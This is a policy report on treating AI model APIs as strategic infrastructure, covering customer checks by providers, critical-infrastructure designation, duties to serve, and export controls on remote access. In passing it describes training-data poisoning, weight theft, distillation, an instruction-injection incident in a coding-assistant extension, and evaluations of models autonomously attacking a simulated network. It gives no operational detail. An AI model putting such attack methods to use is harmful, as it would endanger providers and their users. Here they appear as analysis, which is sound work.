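# AI Model APIs as Strategic Infrastructure, and Know-Your-Customer Duties for Model Providers

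## Model APIs, strategic infrastructure and customer checks: what the terms mean

An application programming interface (API) is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. A model API lets a customer's software send requests to an AI model that runs on the computers of the provider or a partner cloud company. The customer sends text, images or files and gets an answer back, while the model stays on those computers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, offer their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) this way.

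The arrangement gives the provider considerable control over who uses a model and for what, and governments have started to treat that control as a security matter. This has led to two ideas. One is that access to frontier models is strategic infrastructure, which a state should protect, restrict or guarantee. The other is that model providers should be legally required to know who their customers are, as banks are. How the two ideas work together depends on what a provider can observe about its customers and their use of the model.

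### One request, step by step

A hypothetical public hospital in Portugal uses software that sends a doctor's notes to an American model and gets back a draft discharge letter. The mechanics come from documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

Somebody at the hospital first opens an account. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lists what the company collects from account holders: name, contact details, date of birth, login credentials, payment information and transaction history. Most of this is what the customer typed in. OpenAI can already refuse customers at this point because of their location. According to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, anyone who tries to sign up or create a key from a country that is not on the company's list of supported countries gets an error message.

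The hospital then creates an API key, a long secret string that its software attaches to each request. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, every request carries either the key or a short-lived token, and the response includes identifiers for the request and for the organisation that owns the key. OpenAI likewise counts each request as usage by a particular organisation and project, and a revoked key stops working within a few seconds. The provider can therefore tie every request to an account and close that account's access almost at once. But the key shows only that the sender has it, so the provider can't use it to distinguish the hospital from a contractor who copied it or a thief.

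A request can also fail for billing reasons. OpenAI's *Error codes* covers a prepaid balance that has run out, a monthly spending limit set by the customer, and a monthly usage limit set by OpenAI. Anthropic puts each organisation on a usage tier that caps its monthly spending and its requests per minute. Both companies therefore see how much a customer uses and how fast. Of the items described so far, the payment card is the only one that another firm, the issuing bank, has had some reason to check.

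Each request also comes from an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, and OpenAI infers a rough location from it. OpenAI answers requests from unsupported countries with an error. The hospital can tighten this further with an allowlist of the addresses its own software uses. OpenAI then rejects requests from any other address, even if the key is valid. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* (2026) describes a similar check for large business customers. An allowlist is normally optional, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells customers using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist security model, to set one up before they send any requests. An address shows only where traffic left a network, so if the hospital's software runs on a rented server in Ireland, its requests appear to come from Ireland.

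The prompt must also reach the provider in a form its software can read, so that the model can answer it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, which the company introduced with GPT-5. If an organisation's requests repeatedly cross a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

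OpenAI's *Your data* says that, by default, prompts, answers and classifier results can stay in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or to protect others from harm. A hospital would probably apply for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI leaves customer content out of those logs. OpenAI has to approve the application, and it may make particular models ineligible for particular customers. For models that it rates High or Critical in cybersecurity, it still screens each request from customers with Zero Data Retention. The hospital could also arrange for OpenAI to process and store its content in Europe, at a 10% surcharge for newer models, though account and billing data may still be stored elsewhere.

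OpenAI can hold an answer for further checks before returning it, and if the answer fails them, no text appears. Customers with Zero Data Retention can get a cybersecurity refusal partway through an answer.

Suppose 400 doctors share the hospital's one account. The provider cannot tell them apart unless the hospital labels them, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. The label is a "safety identifier", typically a scrambled version of the username, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes it as a way to trace activity to one end user. It lets OpenAI block one doctor without learning the doctor's name. Without identifiers, one person's suspicious cybersecurity requests can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily.

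Much of this changes if the hospital buys through a cloud company. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On the cloud platforms, the customer logs in and pays through the cloud company's systems. Anthropic operates the service on some of these platforms, and the cloud company operates it on others, such as Amazon Bedrock. The cloud company, rather than the model's developer, may therefore hold the customer's name and card details. A reseller, which buys access and supplies it to its own customers, adds another company between the developer and the customer.

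### Rented computers and downloaded weights

A hospital with enough engineers could rent computing power and run a model of its choice. In this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the cloud company supplies processors, storage and networking, and the customer brings the software. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what a company that rents out AI chips can see. The company bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how much computing each customer uses. It also knows what kind of chips they are and how they are connected. It doesn't need to look at the customer's code or data to know this, and some providers sell "confidential" computing designed to make looking technically impossible. Providers can't always tell whether a customer is training a model or only running one, since both can use a lot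 of computing.

A company that rents out computers can still switch them off. Egan and Heim contrast this with exported chips, which nobody can recall and whose later use nobody can control. An open-weight model is in much the same position as an exported chip. Its weights, the numbers set by training, are a file that anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. The developer may learn that somebody downloaded the file, but can't see the prompts used afterwards or revoke access.

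The hospital can also combine the two by running downloaded weights on rented chips. The cloud company then sees a paying customer and the chip-hours used, the model's developer sees nothing, and only the hospital needs to see the doctors' notes. A model API can provide more information for customer checks than rented chips or downloaded weights, because one company's systems can hold the customer's identity, usage and content.

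### Three meanings of strategic infrastructure

People who call frontier models strategic infrastructure can mean quite different things by it.

Some people who call model APIs strategic infrastructure mean that others depend on the service, so it has to keep running. Laws on critical infrastructure rest on the same idea and cover systems whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried urges European governments and organisations to treat frontier models as "critical digital infrastructure" and to plan for losing access with little notice. She sees a similar concern in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use, because an army may regard a supplier that can suspend its service in a crisis as a weakness.

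Others mean that the model is a capability a state wants to keep from its rivals. Fried describes American policy as extending existing restrictions on advanced chips to AI models. One worry is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers and so copies part of that model's ability.

The remaining sense is fair access, as with railways and telephone networks, where the operator must offer the service to everyone on published and reasonable terms. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, comes close to this when it asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse the excluded have. It doesn't call for a duty to serve everyone. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more access than the public, but objects that each company and government sets its own terms.

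The Portuguese hospital fares differently under each. A regulator who cared about continuity would want long notice before any withdrawal, a fallback the hospital has tested, and perhaps priority for the hospital when capacity runs short. Portugal has good reason to treat the model as essential to its hospitals, but an American regulator would presumably put American hospitals first.

When the aim is denial, the same hospital is a foreign customer, and its nationality, its owners and possibly its staff matter. The long notice that continuity calls for undermines denial, because it gives an adversary time to take what it wants before access ends. The American order of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend access to two models for "any foreign national", without distinguishing a hospital from a hostile intelligence service.

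Fair access would give the hospital the published price, reasons for any refusal and a way to appeal. It wouldn't guarantee that the model is running, since an outage that affects all customers equally is fair. Giving the hospital priority in the queue is also hard to reconcile with fair access, because another customer's request then has to wait.

These aims sometimes overlap. A provider that secures its servers against intruders both protects the hospital's service and keeps the model out of a rival's hands. But a legislator who declares model APIs strategic infrastructure without defining the term could impose conflicting duties on providers.

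### Know your customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where governments use them against money laundering and terrorist financing. In the United States, the duties are based on the Bank Secrecy Act and later amendments such as the USA PATRIOT Act, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces them. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, issues 40 recommendations that member states turn into national law. The six duties that Egan and Heim list for American financial institutions fall into four parts.

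**Identification** means collecting information about who the customer is. A bank does this through a customer identification program (CIP), a written procedure for collecting and verifying that information. For the hospital, the information might be its legal name, registered address, tax number and the name of the person who signs the contract.

**Verification** means checking those facts against a source the customer doesn't control, such as an official register or an identity document. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. A FinCEN definition that Egan and Heim quote covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. Identifying the owner is easy for a public hospital but takes more work for a private clinic that belongs to a holding company in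 another country.

**Risk assessment** is a judgement about what the customer might do. The bank checks customers it judges riskier more closely, which the rules call enhanced due diligence. The Task Force publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards and asks its members to apply enhanced due diligence to customers from those countries.

**Monitoring and reporting** continue for as long as the customer stays. The bank compares account activity with what it expected and reports anything suspicious to the government, along with transactions of more than $10,000 in a day.

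A CIP is therefore only part of KYC. A firm can have a verified name on file without having assessed the customer. Conversely, OpenAI's classifiers may flag a dangerous request from an account whose owner's identity has not been verified.

Outside banking, monitoring can also involve different information. A bank sees the amount of a payment and the parties to it, and a company that rents out chips sees how many chip-hours a customer uses. A model provider can see what customers ask the model. "Monitoring" could therefore mean tracking how much a customer uses the model and from where, or screening what a hospital's doctors write about their patients. The usual definitions of KYC don't specify which, so anyone who drafts a duty for model providers has to specify what it covers.

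Of the three senses of strategic infrastructure, only denial needs KYC, and it needs all four parts when the rule singles out particular people or organisations. A provider can't apply a list of banned customers without knowing who its customers are. Banned customers can give a false name if the provider doesn't verify identities, or use a front company if it checks only the company's own papers. A customer who passes every check may still sell access to someone else a few months later. When the June 2026 order came, Anthropic had no technical means of filtering users by nationality in real time, according to Fried, so it switched both models off for everyone. Cruder kinds of denial, such as blocking a whole country by network address or refusing a dangerous request whoever sends it, can work without KYC.

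Continuity mostly doesn't require KYC, because a provider can hold spare capacity, defend its servers and give notice of changes without knowing who its customers are. The exception is giving some customers priority in a shortage. To serve hospitals first, the provider has to identify the customers who claim to be hospitals and verify that they are, but it doesn't have to report anything to the government.

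Fair access doesn't require customer checks either, and each check gives the provider another reason to refuse someone. Checks are needed when the published terms reserve some capabilities for vetted customers, an arrangement called trusted access, because applicants then have to prove that they qualify. RUSI's question about recourse applies to the check as much as to the tier. A hospital that fails verification because an official register is out of date needs someone at the provider who can review the case and correct the error.

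## Designating AI model services as critical infrastructure

American law deals with continuity mainly through the concept of critical infrastructure. The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their failure or destruction would do debilitating harm to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

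A model can qualify as critical infrastructure because the definition includes virtual assets. The definition considers the effects of losing a system, not the misuse of a working one. A model that hospitals can't work without may therefore qualify even if nobody misuses it, but the danger of a model that helps criminals write malware doesn't by itself make it critical infrastructure.

### How a sector is designated

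The US government organises critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care, financial services, communications and information technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that presidential directives set up this system. Each sector has a lead agency, called its sector risk management agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates these agencies and leads several sectors itself.

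A new sector starts with a recommendation. A 2021 defence law told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the existing sectors and recommend additions, and CISA then proposed four tests for candidates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report from an American non-profit group, sets them out:

1. The candidate is a coherent collection of assets, systems or networks with common functions.
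2. Disrupting it would have debilitating effects.
3. Existing rules don't adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that designation offers.

The President then decides and assigns a lead agency. Choosing that agency can be the hardest part. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former Homeland Security official Matt Hayden says that during the attempt to create a space sector, every agency had to agree on who would lead, which made it very difficult to finish the documents.

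President Biden issued the directive, National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), in April 2024 to replace President Obama's 2013 directive. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure policy as part of a plan to move responsibility for preparedness to state and local governments. A year later, the Congressional Research Service found that the policy documents due under that order were still not available. CISA's October 2026 strategy, which ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* summarises, still relies on sector risk management agencies. NSM-22 therefore appears to remain the governing directive in late 2026, although the administration has changed many of the arrangements around it.

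AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. A government statement of 2 December 2026, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), still lists developers of "super intelligence" (the administration's term for advanced AI) separately from "our critical infrastructure providers". The wording of a press statement is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

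### What designated firms get and what they owe

Designation mostly brings firms help. According to CyberScoop, they can get incident response, security software, threat intelligence and support in keeping their operations running, often for free. They can also join councils where companies and officials confidentially discuss weaknesses.

The Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework for these councils in March 2025 and replaced it only in July 2026, with a system called ANCHOR-CI. The new system has separate councils for designated sectors, cross-sector threats, industries and regions. It also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so a model provider could be added without a new AI sector.

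NSM-22 adds a list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could cause cascading damage across the country. Federal agencies use the list to decide where to focus their effort, and it can inform the security requirements they apply.

The main general duty is to report incidents, and it isn't fully in place. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered firms to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and was still scheduling town hall meetings about its scope and burden in May 2026 (CISA, 2026). In *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, the lawyers Brown, Brown and White (2026) expected the final rule that autumn.

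Under the proposal, a firm would decide which sector best matched its business. It would be covered if it exceeded a size threshold or met criteria specific to that sector. A large model provider might therefore have to report as an information technology firm even if the President never designates AI.

Stronger powers come from separate statutes. During a declared grid emergency, for example, the Secretary of Energy can order operators of critical electric infrastructure to take specified measures. That authority comes from a law written for the electricity grid, so a President could not give a lead agency for AI the same power over model providers just by adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors.

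Designating a sector as critical infrastructure does not by itself require its companies to check their customers. Financial services is a designated sector, but banks must identify their customers because of the Bank Secrecy Act, regardless of the designation. If a President designated AI, OpenAI would not have to verify its accounts unless Congress created that duty or an agency found authority for it in another law.

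### The case for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the President to designate AI as critical infrastructure in a national security memorandum. The group first points to attacks that have no close equivalent in ordinary software. An attacker can poison a model's training data, causing faults that are hard to notice because the model's answers vary anyway. Thieves can steal the weights. A competitor can send huge numbers of requests through the API and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

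The report also discusses concentration, since a handful of companies build the models on which other software depends, and their training data overlaps. It borrows the term "algorithmic monoculture" from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When many institutions use the same model, they can all fail in the same way at the same time. A flaw in one model can also reach the products built on it.

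The services are also vulnerable to physical disruption. Traffic from data centres in different places passes through a small number of internet exchange points, and many data centres have only short-term backup power. A data centre with working generators still can't deliver answers if its fibre links are cut. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

These examples don't all support the same conclusion. The report's clearest case of a flaw reaching many users is a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Someone inserted malicious instructions into the official extension, which had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. But the attacker tampered with software that programmers install on their own machines, not with the model behind it, and ordinary software supply chains have the same weakness. The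 Iranian attack hit cloud facilities, which support many services besides AI.

The report defines the sector broadly, as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose primary purpose is developing, training, deploying or operating AI systems. A hospital that uses a model therefore stays in the health sector. The report divides the AI sector into four parts: models and their software, computing facilities, specialised hardware, and the systems that deliver models to users, which include model APIs. Other infrastructure counts as part of the sector only if it is built specifically for AI computing, so the definition covers a dedicated power plant on a data-centre campus but not the regional grid.

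Such a boundary is coherent on paper, but it puts chip factories and APIs in one sector even though they have few security problems in common. The government has drawn boundaries too widely before. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos and water parks. A later, more selective list held 1,404 assets by May 2021, only 88 of them in the most critical class. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a filter in which CISA and NIST would classify systems by how advanced they are, where customers use them and what harm they could do. That classification would determine which organisations are included.

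The group would give the new sector its own lead agency and a place in the government's biennial risk plan. The agency would write security standards and identify the systemically important companies that should get federal help first. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to AI and share what they could with industry. The lead agency could also coordinate financing, faster permits and use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production in the national interest. Congress would create a task force to audit data centres and fund research into securing them. Jessica Maksimov, a co-author, told CyberScoop that CISA should be the lead agency because it already has that role for eight sectors and works across departments.

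None of this involves checking customers. The audits would cover "personnel security", but that means the people who work in data centres. The report mentions that Shenzhen University, a Chinese institution with state links, got access to advanced Nvidia chips by renting them from Amazon. Better physical security at the data centre would have made no difference in that case, because the possible threat was a paying customer.

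### Dependence and concentration in figures

Justifying designation requires evidence that losing the service would be debilitating, but the figures in Americans for Responsible Innovation's report mostly show that people use AI a lot. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. A 2025 survey found that 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. Microsoft's chief executive says that AI writes about 30% of the company's code.

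What breaks during an outage, and how long repairs take, would be better evidence that AI model services are critical than how often people use them. People could do without many things they use every day for a month, and a programmer whose AI assistant stops working can still write code, more slowly. In June 2026, an American order took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days, but this was a small-scale test because customers could still use other models. We would learn much more from a simultaneous failure of several providers, but nobody has good data on one.

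The usual source on market concentration is *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a December 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The report drew on a survey of about 500 American business decision-makers and put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, for a combined 88%. The ranking deserves some suspicion because Menlo has invested in Anthropic. The combined share matters more for critical infrastructure, and Menlo has less to gain by exaggerating it. The figures date from 2025, in a market that changes quickly, and they cover businesses, so they are weak evidence about hospitals or public agencies.

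### Objections to designation

If customers can switch models, losing any one provider may be only an inconvenience. Switching is technically easy for simple uses because many APIs accept similar requests. Some companies already send their requests to several providers. Much of infrastructure policy since about 2013 has also relied on resilience. The Congressional Research Service contrasts protecting particular assets with making the whole system resilient, so that no single asset remains critical. A hospital that has a tested second model has applied the resilience approach to its own operations.

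Actual switching seems to be rare. In an earlier Menlo survey, from July 2025, only 11% of respondents had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to newer models from their existing provider. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied rather than stuck. But a hospital that has tested its software with one model has to test it again with another. If a provider with 40% of the market failed, its rivals might also lack the computing power to serve all its customers at once. Open-weight models are a partial fallback, although they trail the best closed ones. Switching also doesn't protect against a flaw that several models share because they were trained on the same data. On balance, the ability to switch weakens the case for treating any single provider as critical more than it weakens the case for worrying about providers collectively.

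A second objection is that the existing sectors are adequate. Model providers fit reasonably well into information technology, and CISA's director can now add companies one by one. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy already includes data centres among the infrastructure to be secured, according to Mondaq's *White House's New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries*. CISA is also focusing less on broad sectors. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, says in GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* that the agency is concentrating on the particular systems whose disruption would do the most damage. Starks (2026) reported in November, in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, that CISA had picked about 100 companies for targeted security talks.

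Americans for Responsible Innovation replies by comparing AI with two candidates that failed in 2024, space systems and the bioeconomy. It argues that space already had regulators and that the bioeconomy's risks resembled those of other sectors, whereas AI has no adequate regulator and faces threats of its own. This argument distinguishes AI from the bioeconomy better than it does from space. Officials quoted in the report said a space sector made little sense because space was already part of "many different sectors", and the report shows at length that AI is too. Unusual threats are a good reason to have officials who understand model weights and data poisoning, but those officials could work within the information technology sector.

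The choice of CISA is also open to doubt. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency went through broad staff cuts, never replaced its chief AI officer and did not get initial access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, when other agencies did. Geller (2026) observed in October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that CISA also had no visible part in the White House's AI task force. In November, that task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Developers may therefore get their own reporting rules before the question of a critical infrastructure sector is settled.

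The remaining worry is that designation would entrench the biggest companies. They would sit on the councils, whose key meetings are exempt from public transparency laws, and help shape standards that smaller competitors must later meet. Faster permits and federal financing would also go mostly to firms that build large data centres. Companies can also invoke the label in disputes it was never meant for. When CISA published advisory guidelines on critical workers in March 2020, some business leaders cited them as authority to ignore local closure orders.

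Starting reporting duties above a size threshold, as in CISA's proposed rule, can limit this, and so can free security help, which is worth more to a small company than to a rich one. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that designation should bring resources and shared expectations for recovery without rigid checklists. That would keep costs down for newcomers, but the government would also be giving powerful companies valuable help and asking for little in return. Requiring the companies to keep serving their customers would give the public more in exchange for that help.

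### A duty to serve

Designating an AI model service as critical infrastructure doesn't oblige the provider to guarantee access. The provider may still raise its prices, retire a model or drop a customer, so people who want guaranteed access look instead to the law on common carriers and utilities.

Railways and telephone companies are common carriers, which must serve the public at large. The US Communications Act of 1934 requires telephone carriers to charge just and reasonable rates and forbids unreasonable discrimination. A carrier generally needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission to end service to a community. Electricity companies usually have to serve everyone in their area, in return for a protected territory and regulated prices.

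Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) draw on this tradition in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that parts of the AI supply chain are concentrated like older infrastructure industries, and that rules such as non-discrimination could suit them. If a few companies control something that everyone else needs, they can favor some customers over others. For example, a model provider that also sells medical software might give its own product better access than a competitor's.

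Unlike a local electricity network, no model provider has a monopoly that forces customers to use it. But competition doesn't settle whether providers should have a duty to serve, because the common law also imposed that duty on competing innkeepers and ferrymen.

Refusals are a harder problem because a model provider, unlike a telephone company, produces the content it delivers, and declining some requests is part of how it makes the product safe. American railways have a common-carrier duty to serve that covers chlorine and other poisonous gases. In 2009 the federal regulator told Union Pacific that it had to quote rates for chlorine shipments the railway would rather have avoided. A similarly strict duty could force a model provider to sell advanced hacking capabilities to anyone who paid its published price.

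EU banking law offers a better compromise by combining a duty to serve customers with a duty to check them. The 2014 Payment Accounts Directive gives consumers who are legally resident in the EU the right to a basic bank account. A bank must still refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering rules, and it normally has to tell the applicant why. A rule for model APIs could work the same way, with ordinary models open to everyone who passes a basic check and stricter conditions for dangerous capabilities. The rule would still have to set who gets served first when computing power runs short.

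In the United States, a right to AI model service would almost certainly need a new law. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even broadband internet access is an "information service", which the Communications Act exempts from common-carrier rules. A service that composes text is even less like telephone service than broadband is. A duty that applied only to companies would also not constrain governments, so a right to service would have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026 only if it had bound the state as well.

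### European and British rules for critical suppliers

European law addresses dependence on a supplier by regulating the supplier's security and the customer's preparations for losing the service. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive from 2022, mostly applies to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services and data centres. They must manage their security risks, send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of it. The directive doesn't list AI model providers as a separate category, but a model API could arguably count as a cloud service because the directive's concept of cloud computing includes software that customers use remotely.

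NIS2 requires customer checks only from companies that register internet domain names. They must collect their customers' names and contact details and have procedures for verifying them. This requirement has its own article, and the general security duties that apply to cloud companies include nothing similar.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, regulates supply contracts more closely. Each bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers so that supervisors can see where many banks depend on the same company. For important functions, the bank needs an exit plan, and its contract must require the supplier to keep working for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. A hospital worried about a sudden cut-off would want similar protection, but DORA covers only finance, and no contract can override a foreign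 government's order.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities can also designate a supplier as critical. They must by law consider how widely its failure would spread, how many important institutions rely on it and how easily customers could replace it. A lead overseer can then demand information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore gets it from a designated supplier, although Anthropic, which develops the model, is not designated.

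Britain has a comparable regime for what it calls critical third parties. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators then supervise the services it provides to the financial sector. Their rules, in force since January 2025, cover incident reporting, testing and recovery plans. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, including model developers. That month the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

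## Treating remote access to a model as an export

Export controls are meant to keep particular countries, companies or people from obtaining a capability, unlike rules for critical suppliers, which are meant to keep a service running. American export law was developed for things that cross a border, such as machine tools, blueprints and software. A customer who calls a model API from abroad receives only the model's answers, so it isn't obvious that anyone has exported anything.

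### What access adds to a dangerous capability

The security case for restricting access depends on frontier models letting people do harm that they couldn't otherwise do. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network and told models to take it over. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10.

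There were too few attempts for the gap between the two models to be meaningful. The tests show that a model can carry out a long attack with little human help, which matters most to attackers who lack skilled staff. But the simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company. The institute also tested the models alone, rather than comparing attackers with and without a model, so it didn't measure the effect of access.

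In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.759).

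Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial with only nine successes would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models gave novices a virologist's skills, but it is weak evidence about 2026 models and doesn't cover trained scientists working for a hostile state.

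The value of an export control on a model depends on how much better that model is than whatever the blocked user would turn to instead. If a Chinese laboratory can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, blocking the API achieves little. Neither experiment measured this difference. The evidence supports a reasonable case for controlling who can use the strongest hacking capabilities, and a much weaker one for cutting foreigners off from frontier models in general.

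### Items, exports and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Congress gave it this authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The regulations apply to items, which are commodities (such as chips), software and technology. "Technology" has a narrow meaning here, roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Renting out a computer or answering a question is a service, not an item, although a service can involve handing over an item.

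An export happens when someone ships or transmits an item out of the United States. Emailing a controlled blueprint to Toronto is an export, and so is mailing it. A re-export happens when someone sends the item from one foreign country to another. US export rules also cover some transfers within a foreign country.

If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law also treats this as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the building. This is called a deemed export. A foreign person here is someone who isn't a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The rule doesn't cover compiled software, the version that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

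Not every export requires a licence. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items and the destinations for which they need a licence. An item that isn't on the list can usually go to most countries without one. It still needs a licence if the destination is under embargo, the recipient is on a blacklist, or the exporter knows of a prohibited use such as a weapons programme.

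### Why remote use was not an export

Companies began asking BIS about cloud computing long before anyone sold access to language models, and BIS replied in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. The 2009 opinion based its reasoning on the definition of an item. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that a company providing computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A company doesn't export a server by letting a customer use it remotely, though the customer may be exporting any data they send to a server abroad.

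The 2011 opinion concluded that a cloud company didn't need deemed-export licences for the foreign technicians who ran its network, because it wasn't the exporter of its customers' data. In 2014 BIS concluded that customers abroad who use software on a remote server without downloading it don't receive an export of the software.

A model API fits the 2014 reasoning well because the weights stay on the provider's computers and the customer receives text the model generates. If an answer contains controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for making a listed component, sending it abroad might be an export of that technology, but this doesn't make using the model an export.

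The opinions interpret the regulations as they stood, so BIS can revise the regulations if the statute allows it. The main legal dispute about the rules that followed is whether the 2018 Act gives BIS that authority.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also created the first specific control on model weights. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), sending the weights of the most advanced models to any country would have required a licence or an exception. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, except those whose developers had published the weights.

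Even this rule did not cover ordinary API use, because an API customer never receives the weights. It would have affected a developer that wanted to copy its model to a data centre abroad and serve customers from there. Controlling such copies lets a government influence where a model runs, but not who sends it requests.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that BIS wouldn't enforce the rule, so the control on weights had no practical effect. BIS also published a policy statement on rented computing, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. Under the statement, supplying chips or services to a data centre that trained models for a company based in China was a "red flag" that the exporter had to investigate, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence.

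Commerce drafted a replacement and withdrew it in March 2026. The old rule remained in the regulations for a year and a half while the government ignored it. BIS repealed the old rule in November 2026, which also removed the control on model weights.

### Two bills called the Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have tried to solve the problem by changing the statute. The House passed its Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. In the debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. The bill's text covers much more than chips. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a month earlier, is far narrower.

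| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item within US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Type of access | Any network connection, including the internet | Infrastructure as a service only |
| Where the user is | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and away from the item |
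| Risk that Commerce must find | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

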